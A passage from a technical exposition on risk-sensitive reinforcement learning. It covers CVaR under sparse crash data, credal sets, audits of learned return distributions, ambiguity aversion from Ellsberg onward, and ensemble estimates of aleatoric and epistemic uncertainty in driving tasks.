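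An agent that knew these probabilities and used CVaR at α = 0.1 would take the detour, because crashes would make up all of the worst tenth of drives on the short route, giving it a CVaR of about −12. But if the agent has recorded no crashes, the short route appears to return 32 every time, so its estimated CVaR is 32 at every α.

Clean records are common when data are scarce. Ten visits to one cell produce no crash 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

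Rarer hazards take more observations to detect. On a larger map, Löhr and colleagues placed a belt of hazard cells twelve rows deep across the direct route, with a crash probability of 1.2 per cent per cell. Crossing it caused a crash on about 13.5 per cent of drives. The point-estimate CVaR agent still took the shortcut with 67 observations of every hazard cell. With 90 observations it did so in 73 per cent of the datasets, and it was safe only with 167 or more. Even with 67 observations per cell, the records contained many crashes, but about 45 per cent of the belt's 329 cells would still have no recorded crash. This is probably why the agent could find a path that looked free of risk, although it was as dangerous as any other path across the belt.

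A smaller α does not help when an outcome's estimated probability is zero, because the opponent in the dual form of CVaR can only multiply the estimated probabilities. An estimate above zero may also be too low to change the agent's choice. At α = 0.1, the opponent can raise an estimated 5 per cent chance of crashing on the small map's short route to 50 per cent. The CVaR then falls to about 10.5, and the agent takes the detour. The opponent can raise an estimate of 1 per cent only to 10 per cent, which gives a CVaR of 27.7, and the agent still takes the short route.

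### Planning with a range of probabilities

Löhr and colleagues' remedy is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. In the driving task it is a range of crash probabilities for each cell. The range includes every probability that explains the record at least 15 per cent as well as the best-fitting one. After k visits without a crash, the best fit is zero, which predicts the record with certainty. A crash probability of p predicts it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The upper end of the range is therefore:

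p_max = 1 − 0.15^(1/k)

This gives 0.85 after one clean visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The number of visits, which cancelled out of the quantile loss, now determines how much danger the agent allows for. The agent then looks for the policy whose CVaR is highest under the worst probabilities in the ranges:

maximise over π: min CVaR_α(G^π), over all crash probabilities in the ranges

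(The algorithm actually maximises a lower bound on this worst-case CVaR.) The credal agent avoided every crash on the larger map too.

The rule relies on a well-explored alternative. The agent also allows for undiscovered danger in the ordinary cells, each of which it has observed 1,000 times without a crash. The upper limit on the crash probability is 0.19 per cent per cell, which gives a worst-case crash probability of 4.6 per cent over the detour's 25 ordinary cells. With 100 observations per cell, the same formula would give 38 per cent, and the detour would look more dangerous than the short route really is.

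The experiment did not measure how much the agent loses through unnecessary caution, because the hazard cells were dangerous in every run. If they had been harmless, the agent would have lost 18 points per drive by taking the detour. It would have kept taking the detour even after fifty visits to each cell without a crash, because the worst-case crash probability of the short route would still be about 11 per cent, enough to fill the worst tenth of drives with crashes.

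### Checking learned risk against a simulator

When crashes are possible but none has been counted, the learned return distribution has too short a tail. Neural networks can also predict risks that do not exist. Prasad (2026) tested for such false risks in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, a single-author preprint from July, by comparing learned return distributions with returns from a restarted simulator.

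Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of small, simplified Atari games. Fifteen used QR-DQN. The others used C51, which learns probabilities for a fixed list of returns, or IQN, which can estimate a quantile at any level.

The audit looks for states where risk could change the agent's decision. It takes the two actions with the highest predicted means and measures how far apart their distributions are, beyond the difference in their means:

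gap = average distance between matching quantiles − difference in means

For the taxi's two routes, matching quantiles differ by 12 minutes on average and the means differ by 3, so the gap is 9 minutes. The gap is zero if one action is at least as good at every quantile, because that action is then preferable under every sensible risk measure. A positive gap means the agent has predicted a risk trade-off, such as the one between the fast but unreliable route through the centre and the steady ring road.

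For each agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by predicted gap and audited 49 of them, including 14 from the top 2 per cent. Each audit restarted the simulator from the state 2,000 times for each of the two actions, and the agent followed its usual policy after the first move. Prasad counted a prediction as refuted if it was larger than the simulated returns could plausibly support, and as confirmed if the simulated gap was too large to be sampling noise.

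The table gives the results for QR-DQN. The last two columns cover only the top-ranked states where one action was clearly safer at α = 0.1, which left between 27 and 35 states per game.

| Game | Strongest predictions refuted | All predictions confirmed | Safer action chosen by predicted CVaR | Safer action chosen by predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84% | 0 of 245 | 81% | 44% |
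| Seaquest | 84% | 0 of 245 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 66% | 0 of 245 | 52% | 48% |

The share of predictions refuted ranged from 40 to 95 per cent across the three algorithms, and none were confirmed after correcting for the number of tests. The clearest failures were in Breakout positions where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the network still predicted a trade-off between the two actions.

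An audit may confirm no predictions because it cannot detect risk. To test this, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a coin-flip gamble with the same mean. The agent can see the size of each gamble. Prasad confirmed 143 of 147 predictions (97 per cent), and the four exceptions were places where the gamble had no stakes. The audit can therefore detect real risk, and QR-DQN can learn risk that is clearly visible to the agent.

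The high refutation rates need careful interpretation, because the games contained few real trade-offs to find. When Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states, 81 per cent of the top predictions were refuted, against 79 per cent without shuffling. The networks were no better than chance at locating their largest predicted risks. Agents trained on the same game from different random starts also predicted risks in different states, which suggests that the predicted spread came from training and not from the game. Longer training did not remove it. In Breakout, the refuted share stayed between 81 and 88 per cent from 500,000 to 3 million steps, while scores rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The convergence theorems do not rule this out, because they cover a table of states under a fixed policy, whereas these agents used neural networks and changed their policies as they learned.

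Prasad drew the audited states from the ordinary play of trained agents, so the audit does not test predictions about unfamiliar situations, where ignorance should matter most. The audit also does not separate ignorance from fitting error. It covers only small games, apart from two ready-made agents for full-size Atari. All 14 of the strongest predictions failed for the Breakout agent, compared with 2 of 14 for the Seaquest agent.

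The prediction errors did not always lead to bad decisions. In Breakout, choosing by predicted CVaR found the safer action almost twice as often as choosing by the mean, but in Seaquest it found the safer action less than half the time. Prasad looked for a sign that users could check in advance to predict which result they would get, but found none that worked across games.

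## Where the risk measure is applied when the model is uncertain

When an agent knows its environment, each policy has one return distribution, so the agent can only apply a risk measure to that distribution. When it doesn't, each policy has a return distribution under every candidate model, and each model has a posterior probability. The agent could apply CVaR to one of those return distributions, to each of them, to a mixture of them, or to the posterior, and the results can differ greatly.

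### Five objectives and one route

Suppose one of the taxi's routes returns 10, or −90 if the taxi crashes, and another always returns 5. The posterior gives probability 0.9 to a harmless model, in which the first route never causes a crash, and 0.1 to a dangerous model, in which it causes one on a quarter of drives. Averaged over both models, the first route has a crash chance of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and an expected return of 7.5, so a risk-neutral agent takes it.

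A risk-averse agent with α = 0.05 has at least five objectives to choose from. Let Z be the return and M the model. The usual choice is the CVaR under the likeliest model, which leaves the dangerous model out of the calculation:

CVaR_α(Z | M = likeliest model) = 10

The agent could instead compute the CVaR in every model and average the results over the posterior. In the dangerous model a quarter of drives end in a crash, so the worst 5 per cent are all crashes and the CVaR is −90:

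E_M[CVaR_α(Z | M)] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0

Or it could average within each model and apply CVaR across the models. Their expected returns are 10 and −15, and the dangerous model has more than enough probability to fill the worst 5 per cent of the posterior:

CVaR_α over M of E[Z | M] = −15

A fourth possibility is to pool the models into one mixed distribution, weighted by the posterior, and take its CVaR. Crashes have probability 0.025 in the mixture, which is half of the worst 5 per cent:

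CVaR_α(Z) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

The agent can also apply CVaR twice, first inside each model and then across the models' results:

CVaR_α over M of CVaR_α(Z | M) = −90

The dual form of CVaR explains why these numbers differ so much. Each equals 10 − 100q, where q is the crash probability after the imaginary opponent changes the odds. At α = 0.05, the opponent may multiply a probability by up to 20. If it can change only the outcome probabilities within each model, it makes a crash certain in the dangerous model, but that model keeps its probability of 0.1, so q = 0.1. If it can change only the models' probabilities, it makes the dangerous model certain, but the crash chance in that model stays at 0.25, so q = 0.25. With the mixed distribution, it raises the crash probability from 0.025 to 0.5. If it can change both the models' probabilities and the outcome probabilities within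 them, it makes a crash certain, so q = 1.

The last column of the table gives the value of a third route, whose crash chance is known to be exactly 0.025.

| Objective | q for the uncertain route | Value of the uncertain route | Value with a known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.025 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| CVaR under the likeliest model | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| Posterior average of each model's CVaR | 0.1 | 0 | −40 |
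| CVaR over the models' expected returns | 0.25 | −15 | 7.5 |
| CVaR of the mixed distribution | 0.5 | −40 | −40 |
| CVaR over models of each model's CVaR | 1 | −90 | −40 |

The safe route is worth 5 under every objective. Only the expected return and the CVaR under the likeliest model lead the taxi to take the uncertain route.

### Which uncertainty each objective avoids

The uncertain route and the known-chance route have the same overall crash probability, so any difference between the last two columns comes from how an objective handles epistemic uncertainty.

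The CVaR under the likeliest model penalizes randomness within that model but ignores uncertainty about which model is correct. The posterior average of the CVaRs penalizes randomness within each model but adds no penalty for uncertainty across models. An agent using this average rates the uncertain route at 0 and the known-chance route at −40, so it prefers the route whose odds it doesn't know. In general, the average of the models' CVaRs can never be lower than the CVaR of their mixture.

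The CVaR over expected returns has the opposite bias. An agent that maximises it is averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral about randomness in outcomes, so it accepts a known 2.5 per cent chance of losing 90. The agent stops being cautious once it has identified the true model. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this suits tasks like autonomous driving, which they consider nearly deterministic, with most uncertainty due to missing information. Driving seems less deterministic than that, since other road users remain unpredictable even to an experienced driver.

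Their experiments give the objective modest support. On a small grid, aversion to ignorance made almost no difference to performance or to the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the agent with the CVaR objective was overly cautious. The agent with the mildest setting of a different, exponential objective was also overly cautious, while agents with stronger settings behaved much like one trained ordinarily. In theory the mildest setting should have been closest to risk-neutral, so noise in training may have mattered more than the objective.

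Two papers from 2025 still apply a risk measure over the posterior. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* applies it to expected rewards and future values at every step. Its formula draws the unknown parameters afresh each time, as though the environment might change between steps. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* lets the designer choose the loss inside each model. If the loss is an ordinary expected cost, the agent is averse only to epistemic uncertainty, but a loss that penalises randomness makes it averse to aleatoric uncertainty too.

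The CVaR of the mixed distribution penalizes total uncertainty regardless of its source, so it is −40 in both cases. Rigter and colleagues chose this objective for their taxi, which also updates its beliefs as it drives and so has to plan for what it will learn.

Applying CVaR twice penalises randomness and ignorance separately. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) develops this idea for decisions over many steps and allows a different risk measure at each level. In a betting problem with few past records of the market, the method's results varied less than those of a standard risk-averse method and a method that planned for the worst distribution. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) estimates a similar double CVaR with an ensemble.

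The double CVaR is usually the harshest of the five, but not always. Suppose α = 0.5 and two models are equally likely. In one the return is always −10, and in the other it is −20 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Each model has a CVaR of −10, so the double CVaR is also −10, but the CVaR of the mixture is −12.5. The mixture's CVaR is lower because it averages the worst outcomes across both models, while the double CVaR uses only each model's own CVaR.

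These distinctions partly depend on using CVaR. An agent could instead maximise the expected value of a utility function U. Such an agent is risk-averse if U is concave, meaning that each extra point of return adds less utility than the one before. Averaging each model's expected utility, E[U(Z) | M], over the posterior gives E[U(Z)], the expected utility of the mixed distribution. The agent therefore treats the 2.5 per cent crash chance the same way whether it comes from randomness or ignorance, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe this average as sensitive only to the environment's randomness. CVaR can treat the two differently because it isn't a plain average over outcomes.

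The objectives also differ in how much evidence of safety an agent needs before it takes the uncertain route. Suppose other drivers report crash-free trips on that route, and each report multiplies the odds of the dangerous model by 0.75. The agent that averages the models' CVaRs starts using the route after three reports. The agents that use the mixed distribution or the CVaR over expected returns need nine, and the agent that applies CVaR twice needs fourteen. If the route is harmless, an agent loses 5 points each time it takes the safe route before switching.

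### Ellsberg's urns

An agent that applies CVaR twice prefers a known 2.5 per cent chance of a crash to an uncertain chance that averages 2.5 per cent. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and its best-known illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes his example, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

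| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring D to C implies the reverse. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires a decision-maker to ignore any event on which two options pay the same. A and B both lose on yellow, and C and D both win on it, so yellow should make no difference to either choice. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that people who choose this way are acting deliberately and following a consistent rule.

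Later experiments found the same pattern among business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and managers, but with exceptions. Ellsberg expected many people to prefer unknown odds when the known chance of winning was only 10 per cent, since the unknown chance might be higher. Kahn and Sarin found in 1988 that people disliked unknown odds when the chance of a loss was small, as with a crash, but tended to like them when it was large. Several studies also found much less ambiguity aversion when people priced each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side.

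Halevy's 2007 experiment bears directly on the choice between the mixed distribution and the double CVaR. He added urns whose contents were decided by known odds, so each bet was a lottery over lotteries. People who valued these bets by their overall odds were typically also neutral towards Ellsberg's unknown urn. They dealt with ignorance by multiplying out the probabilities, which is also how the mixed distribution is calculated.

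### Maxmin and smooth ambiguity aversion

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model that fits Ellsberg's choices, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker has a set Π of probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them:

V(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[u(f)]

Here f is the option and u measures how much the decision-maker values each outcome. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the worst-case expected utilities of bets A, B, C and D are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so A beats B and D beats C. If both models are in the set and utility equals the return, the uncertain route has a value of −15. It would still be −15 if the dangerous model had a probability of one in a million, because the formula doesn't use the models' probabilities. Löhr and colleagues' credal agent works the same way, with CVaR in place of expected utility.

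Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, wanted to separate what a decision-maker believes from how much the decision-maker dislikes ignorance. The maxmin set mixes these up, because a larger Π could mean less information or more caution. If Π contains exactly the distributions that the evidence leaves open, the caution is always extreme. Their alternative keeps a probability for each distribution:

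V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The inner expectation gives the option's expected utility under one distribution π. The function φ transforms this expected utility, and the outer expectation averages the results over the distributions, weighted by the decision-maker's beliefs μ. The curvature of u describes the decision-maker's attitude to known risks, and the curvature of φ describes their attitude to not knowing which distribution is correct. If φ is a straight line, the decision-maker is neutral to ambiguity and maximises expected utility under the mixed distribution. If φ is concave, uncertainty about the expected utility lowers the option's value.

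A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/k)e^(−kx), where a larger k means more aversion to ignorance. On the uncertain route, with u(x) = x, the sure return that the decision-maker considers just as good is:

−(1/k) ln(0.9 e^(−10k) + 0.1 e^(15k))

This gives about 7.2 at k = 0.01, 2.5 at k = 0.1 and −12.7 at k = 1. The agent switches to the safe route at about k = 0.06. As k grows, the value approaches −15, the maxmin answer, so Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the case of infinite ambiguity aversion. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's exponential objective has exactly this form, although they present it as a measure of risk over models.

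Klibanoff and colleagues derived their formula partly from assumptions about bets on which probability distribution is correct. Such bets can be hard to settle. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derived it from preferences over ordinary options, for a decision-maker who believes that experience could eventually reveal the true probabilities.

### Is extra aversion to ignorance rational?

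Klibanoff and colleagues defend it with the example of a manager who consults several experts. The manager estimates that one expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed. This estimate rests on much weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of winning, so the manager acts on it more cautiously. The argument draws on the literature about beliefs that a single prior cannot express, which Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) survey in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*. A critic can reply that someone who must decide at once, like the gambler with a single roll, should treat both 20 per cent chances the same.

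The economist Howard Raiffa tried in 1961 to show that Ellsberg's choices are incoherent. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should presumably prefer a coin flip between A and D to a coin flip between B and C. But both flips win with probability one half whatever colour is drawn, so the two flips are equivalent.

The defender can answer that flipping a coin between B and C removes the ignorance that made each unattractive, because B loses where C wins. Under maxmin, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1/3, but the coin flip between them is worth 1/2. Brewer added in 1963 that Raiffa's comparison requires that the decision-maker can bet on either side of an event. A taxi usually can't do this, since no route pays out exactly when the uncertain one causes a crash.

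A more serious objection concerns plans carried out over time. Machina and Siniscalchi turn the urn problem into a two-stage decision. The agent can stop at once and take a 50 per cent chance of $100, or continue and learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $100. If not, the agent bets on red or black.

At the start, the plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a known chance of 2/3. The plan to bet on red might have a chance of only 1/3, so a maxmin agent plans to continue and bet on black. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in its set, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so the agent switches to red. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have valued continuing at only 1/3 and stopped, even though it had a plan with a 2/3 chance of winning.

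With the same numbers, the agent would pay to avoid free information. Without hearing about yellow, it would choose black over red and keep its 2/3 chance. Hearing about yellow halves that worst-case chance. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never loses by receiving free information, because it could always act as if it had heard nothing.

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider replied by placing a condition on the set of distributions so that the agent's preferences agree at every stage of a particular problem. In the urn example, this means combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. The worst-case chance of black is then 0 both before and after the news, so the agent favours red throughout. However, the enlarged set no longer requires exactly 30 balls to be red.

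Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and change how the agent updates. When the agent chooses between red and black, it still considers the $100 it would have received on yellow, so it sticks to its plan. Critics object that the agent's attitude to ignorance then depends on prizes it can no longer win. Siniscalchi instead accepts the inconsistency. His agent foresees that it would switch to red, so it stops at the start. The agent then doesn't break its plan, but the free information still harms it.

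Hanany and Klibanoff's answer is more natural for a programmed agent than it may be for a person. A designer can fix a policy in advance, including its response to each observation, and the agent will carry it out. An agent that recomputes its policy after every observation may depart from its original plan. But dynamic inconsistency is a poor reason to object to aversion to ignorance in particular. Ma and colleagues point out that applying a risk measure to the total cost can produce inconsistent plans even with a single fixed distribution, so anyone who uses CVaR of the total return already faces the same problem.

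Extra caution also has a practical justification that doesn't depend on disliking ignorance for its own sake. The taxi's 10 per cent probability for the dangerous model depends partly on a prior that somebody chose, and that prior may be wrong. If the probability should be 50 per cent, the uncertain route's expected return is −2.5 instead of 7.5. The dual form of CVaR implies that applying it across the models protects the agent against a prior that makes the dangerous model's probability as little as a twentieth of what it should be, but not against a prior that omits that model.

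## Estimating both uncertainties with ensembles

The taxi in the previous section had two candidate models with known probabilities, so it could calculate any of the five objectives. An agent that uses neural networks has no such candidates, so the designer trains an ensemble of return-distribution learners and treats each as an equally probable candidate. The spread of quantiles within a member then estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between members estimate epistemic uncertainty.

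### Making the members differ

Identical networks with identical training would always agree. Designers therefore give each member different random starting weights, and usually its own random share of the data as well, a technique called the bootstrap. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also add a fixed random network to each member. Member k's prediction for action a in state s becomes:

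Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

Training changes only f_k. The prior function p_k keeps its random weights, and β sets its scale.

Suppose every trip on a road has returned −25, and β is 1. A member whose prior function outputs 8 for that road learns f = −33, and one whose prior function outputs −5 learns f = −20, so both predict −25. On a road the taxi has never driven, there are no data to train f to offset p, so the two predictions will usually differ.

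For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues show that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. In the simplest case the taxi estimates one road's average journey time. If its prior has a standard deviation of 10 minutes and single trips vary with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the variance between members after n trips is:

1 / (n/25 + 1/100)

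This is 100 before the first trip, 20 after one, 2.4 after ten and 0.25 after a hundred. The variance of a single trip stays at 25, so a member that has learned the return distribution should keep predicting that variance however much data it receives.

There is no such proof for deep networks. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that neither theory nor experiments had shown that the uncertainty estimates of deep ensembles shrink as data accumulate, and that nothing guarantees sensible estimates for extreme inputs. The claim about experiments seems too strong, because Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, had already plotted such a decline for a simulated truck, although only for the actions it chose in traffic similar to its training traffic.

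The bootstrap alone gives a poor estimate of uncertainty about dangers the agent has not seen. If ten rolls of the crooked die contain no six, neither does any random sample of them. Similarly, an ensemble that has never received a reward may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues tested this on grids where only one of 2ᴺ possible policies earns a positive return. Among the ensembles they compared, only those with prior functions worked on the larger grids, and their learning time grew roughly as N³.

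Prior functions help less with rare events in familiar places. In Löhr and colleagues' driving task, after a few visits to a hazard cell without a crash, every well-trained ensemble member would predict that crossing it is safe, even though the true crash probability was one in ten. Their predictions would match because each member had learned to cancel its own prior function there.

### Errors that members share

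Disagreement measures only the part of the members' error that differs between them. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. For K members:

expected disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ²

variance of the average prediction's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

With ten members and a correlation of 0.9, the expected disagreement is 0.1σ², while the average prediction's error has a variance of 0.91σ². The agent would underestimate its error variance by a factor of about nine. Adding members would hardly help, because the variance could never fall below 0.9σ² and the expected disagreement would not change.

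Members can share errors because they learn from the same incomplete record, receive the same inputs or use similar networks. If the taxi's camera cannot detect where a pedestrian is looking, no member can learn that this matters. (Tests of joint prediction check something related, whether an ensemble's predictions for different inputs vary together as they should.)

### Two networks and a cliff

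*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the cost low by using only two extra networks, A and B. Its agent, UA-DQN, takes its average returns from a QR-DQN value network and uses A and B only to estimate uncertainty. If y_i is a network's estimate of the i-th quantile, the estimators are:

epistemic variance = ½ × average over i of (y_i^A − y_i^B)²

aleatoric variance = covariance over i of y_i^A and y_i^B

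Half the squared difference between two independent draws is an unbiased estimate of their variance. The covariance measures the spread that both networks predict, while errors specific to one network cancel out on average.

Two networks give precise estimates only if each has many quantile outputs whose errors are largely independent. In a toy problem, the outputs of a network with 10 neurons per layer were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates. With 100 neurons per layer, the estimates came close to those of an ensemble of 20 networks. If both networks overestimate every quantile, the epistemic estimate will probably be too low.

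To choose an action, UA-DQN computes a score for each one and takes the highest:

score = mean − λ σ_aleatoric + √β σ_epistemic × ε

Here ε is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution, λ sets the aversion to randomness, and β sets the amount of exploration. The experiments used λ = 0.5 and β = 0.2. Suppose a familiar road always returns −25 and another road has an estimated mean return of −30 with a standard deviation of 10. If that spread is all aleatoric, the other road scores −35 and the taxi never takes it. If the spread is all epistemic, the random term raises the road's score above −25 about 13 per cent of the time, and the taxi then takes it despite its lower estimated mean return.

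UA-DQN therefore avoids actions whose outcomes it has learned are random and favors actions whose outcomes it is still unsure about. This can be useful in a simulator, where a crash only means a restart. An agent that has to learn from a fixed dataset usually needs to penalize disagreement within the ensemble instead.

The safety test was a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff. Each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. On the ledge, wind has a 5 per cent chance of blowing the agent off the cliff. The ledge route scores 4.8 on average, and the safe route always scores 4. With λ = 0.5, an agent gives up the extra 0.8 points on average and takes the safe route once it estimates the ledge route's standard deviation at more than 1.6.

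Over 30 training runs, ordinary QR-DQN fell most often because it preferred the ledge and also took random actions. UA-DQN with λ = 0 also preferred the ledge and kept falling. Both risk-averse versions learned the safe route, but the one that measured aleatoric uncertainty by a single network's spread took longer to find it, so the version with the covariance estimator fell least. This is an easy test of whether an agent can stay safe while it still knows little about its environment, because the grid has only ten cells and every agent quickly learned to solve it.

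UA-DQN also underestimates epistemic uncertainty about later steps, because A and B learn from the same targets. Suppose a familiar five-minute road leads to one that nobody has driven. If a single network estimates −20 for the unfamiliar road, A and B both learn −25 for the whole route, and their predictions match even though no evidence supports the −20. Osband and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this problem, a learner that fits an independent, uncertain target by squared error ends up with the target's mean and no uncertainty. They avoid the problem by letting each ensemble member learn from its own estimate of the next state. Members that estimate −15 and −45 for the unfamiliar road then predict −20 and −50 for the whole route. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that it measures only "one-step" epistemic uncertainty, but argues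 that this still helps the agent find less-visited actions.

### One total, several splits

Suppose an ensemble has two equally probable members. One predicts the quantiles −1 and +1, and the other predicts −3 and +3. The four numbers have a variance of 5, but published methods divide this variance differently into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

| Method | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Law of total variance | 5 | 0 |
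| UA-DQN's definitions | 4 | 1 |
| UA-DQN's estimators, applied to this pair | 3 | 2 |
| Ensemble quantile networks | 4 | 0 |

Under the law of total variance, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own variances, 1 and 9, which is 5. The epistemic part is zero because both members have a mean of zero. UA-DQN instead averages the members quantile by quantile. These averages are −2 and +2, so the aleatoric variance is 4. At each quantile the members differ from their average by 1, so the epistemic variance is 1.

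The estimators give 3 for aleatoric uncertainty and 2 for epistemic uncertainty because they are designed for networks drawn at random from the posterior. Two independent draws would be the same network half the time, and the epistemic estimate would then be zero. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimates are 4 and 1, the values given by the definitions.

The choice of split matters to a risk-averse agent. The law of total variance correctly gives the variance that will remain, on average, once the agent knows which member is right. But it assigns no epistemic uncertainty to the members' disagreement about risk. At α = 0.5, one member predicts a CVaR of −1 and the other −3, so learning which is right could change the agent's decision. UA-DQN's definition does count this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but its aleatoric variance of 4 is the variance of a distribution that neither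 member predicts.

In this example, a single network's variance is either 1 or 9, with an average of 5. That average overestimates aleatoric uncertainty as UA-DQN defines it, but is correct by the law of total variance. The bias that *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves therefore depends on the paper's own definition of aleatoric uncertainty.

Trained networks may not separate the two quantities, even when both are well defined. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark experiments, aleatoric and epistemic estimates were very strongly correlated. An agent that penalises one and seeks out the other would therefore penalise and reward nearly the same actions.

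### CVaR across the ensemble

Eriksson and colleagues developed SENTINEL-K, an ensemble whose K members are C51 networks. The agent takes the action with the highest double CVaR across the members, which the researchers call composite risk, so it doesn't need to split the variance.

They compare composite risk with an additive version. When they replace variance with a measure such as CVaR, the additive risk is the average of the members' CVaRs. They prove that composite risk is always at least as cautious as additive risk, because the CVaR of a set of numbers cannot exceed their average.

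Eriksson and colleagues also report that composite risk came closer than additive risk to the CVaR of the mixed distribution in a test with 100 bell curves. This doesn't hold in general. For the uncertain route in the previous section, the mixed distribution's CVaR is −40, so the additive value of 0 is closer than the composite value of −90.

Their main experiment simulates a five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. An episode ends after a crash or 40 time steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with standard errors for the crash counts. SENTINEL-4 has four ensemble members.

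| Agent | Return | CVaR at α = 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 ± 14 |
| C51 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 ± 150 |
| SENTINEL-4, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| SENTINEL-4, additive CVaR | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
| SENTINEL-4, composite CVaR | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |

Averaging the members' CVaRs didn't reduce crashes compared with risk neutrality, while taking the CVaR across the members roughly halved them. In this task, the improvement seems to come from aversion to disagreement among the members. UA-DQN crashed more often than plain C51, as one might expect of an agent that seeks out epistemic uncertainty, though the two also differ in how they learn returns. The composite agent didn't have to sacrifice average return for safety, because the highway task's rewards already penalise unsafe driving.

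SENTINEL-K could still miss rare dangers because each member has only a one-in-three chance of receiving any given observation. If these chances are independent, all four members miss an observation about 20 per cent of the time, and only one receives it about 40 per cent of the time, so a single recorded crash could easily reach one member or none. Hoel and colleagues' ten members each have a one-in-two chance, so all of them miss an observation only about one time in a thousand.

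Eriksson and colleagues also weight the ensemble members, intending to give less influence to those whose return distributions lie far from the ensemble's average. Their printed formula has the opposite sign and would favour the outliers. In a pole-balancing task, moderate weighting made the pole fall less often. Giving outliers less influence could be harmful when a danger is rare, because the outlier may be the only member that has learned from a crash.

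Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, likewise argue that adding the two uncertainties understates ignorance. Their agent subtracts one combined variance from its expected return. On two Atari games and a driving simulator, it outperformed agents that used only one kind of uncertainty or a weighted sum of both. But the argument is less convincing for variances than for CVaR, because by the law of total variance the two parts, weighted equally, sum exactly to the total.

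### A truck at a blind junction

Hoel and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when to stop relying on an agent's decisions. Their ensemble has ten members, each with quantile outputs and a prior function. During training, one randomly chosen member controls each episode, which encourages exploration. After training, the agent follows the ensemble's average only if both kinds of uncertainty are below set thresholds. Otherwise, a backup policy stops the vehicle before the junction, or leaves the decision to the agent if it is too late to stop.

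They tested this with a simulated 12-metre truck at a junction where obstacles hide some of the crossing traffic. To make differences between agents easier to see, they programmed the other cars to ignore the truck. The table gives results for dense traffic, averaged over five trained agents with 1,000 test episodes each. The thresholds are standard deviations of the return.

| Agent | Aleatoric threshold | Epistemic threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
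|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | None | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The ensemble halved collisions even without using its uncertainty estimates. With the aleatoric threshold at 1.5, adding an epistemic threshold eliminated the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds. Lowering the aleatoric threshold to 1.0 also eliminated them but added 24 seconds. However, the difference in safety was about three collisions per thousand episodes, and all these tests used the same kind of traffic as the training.

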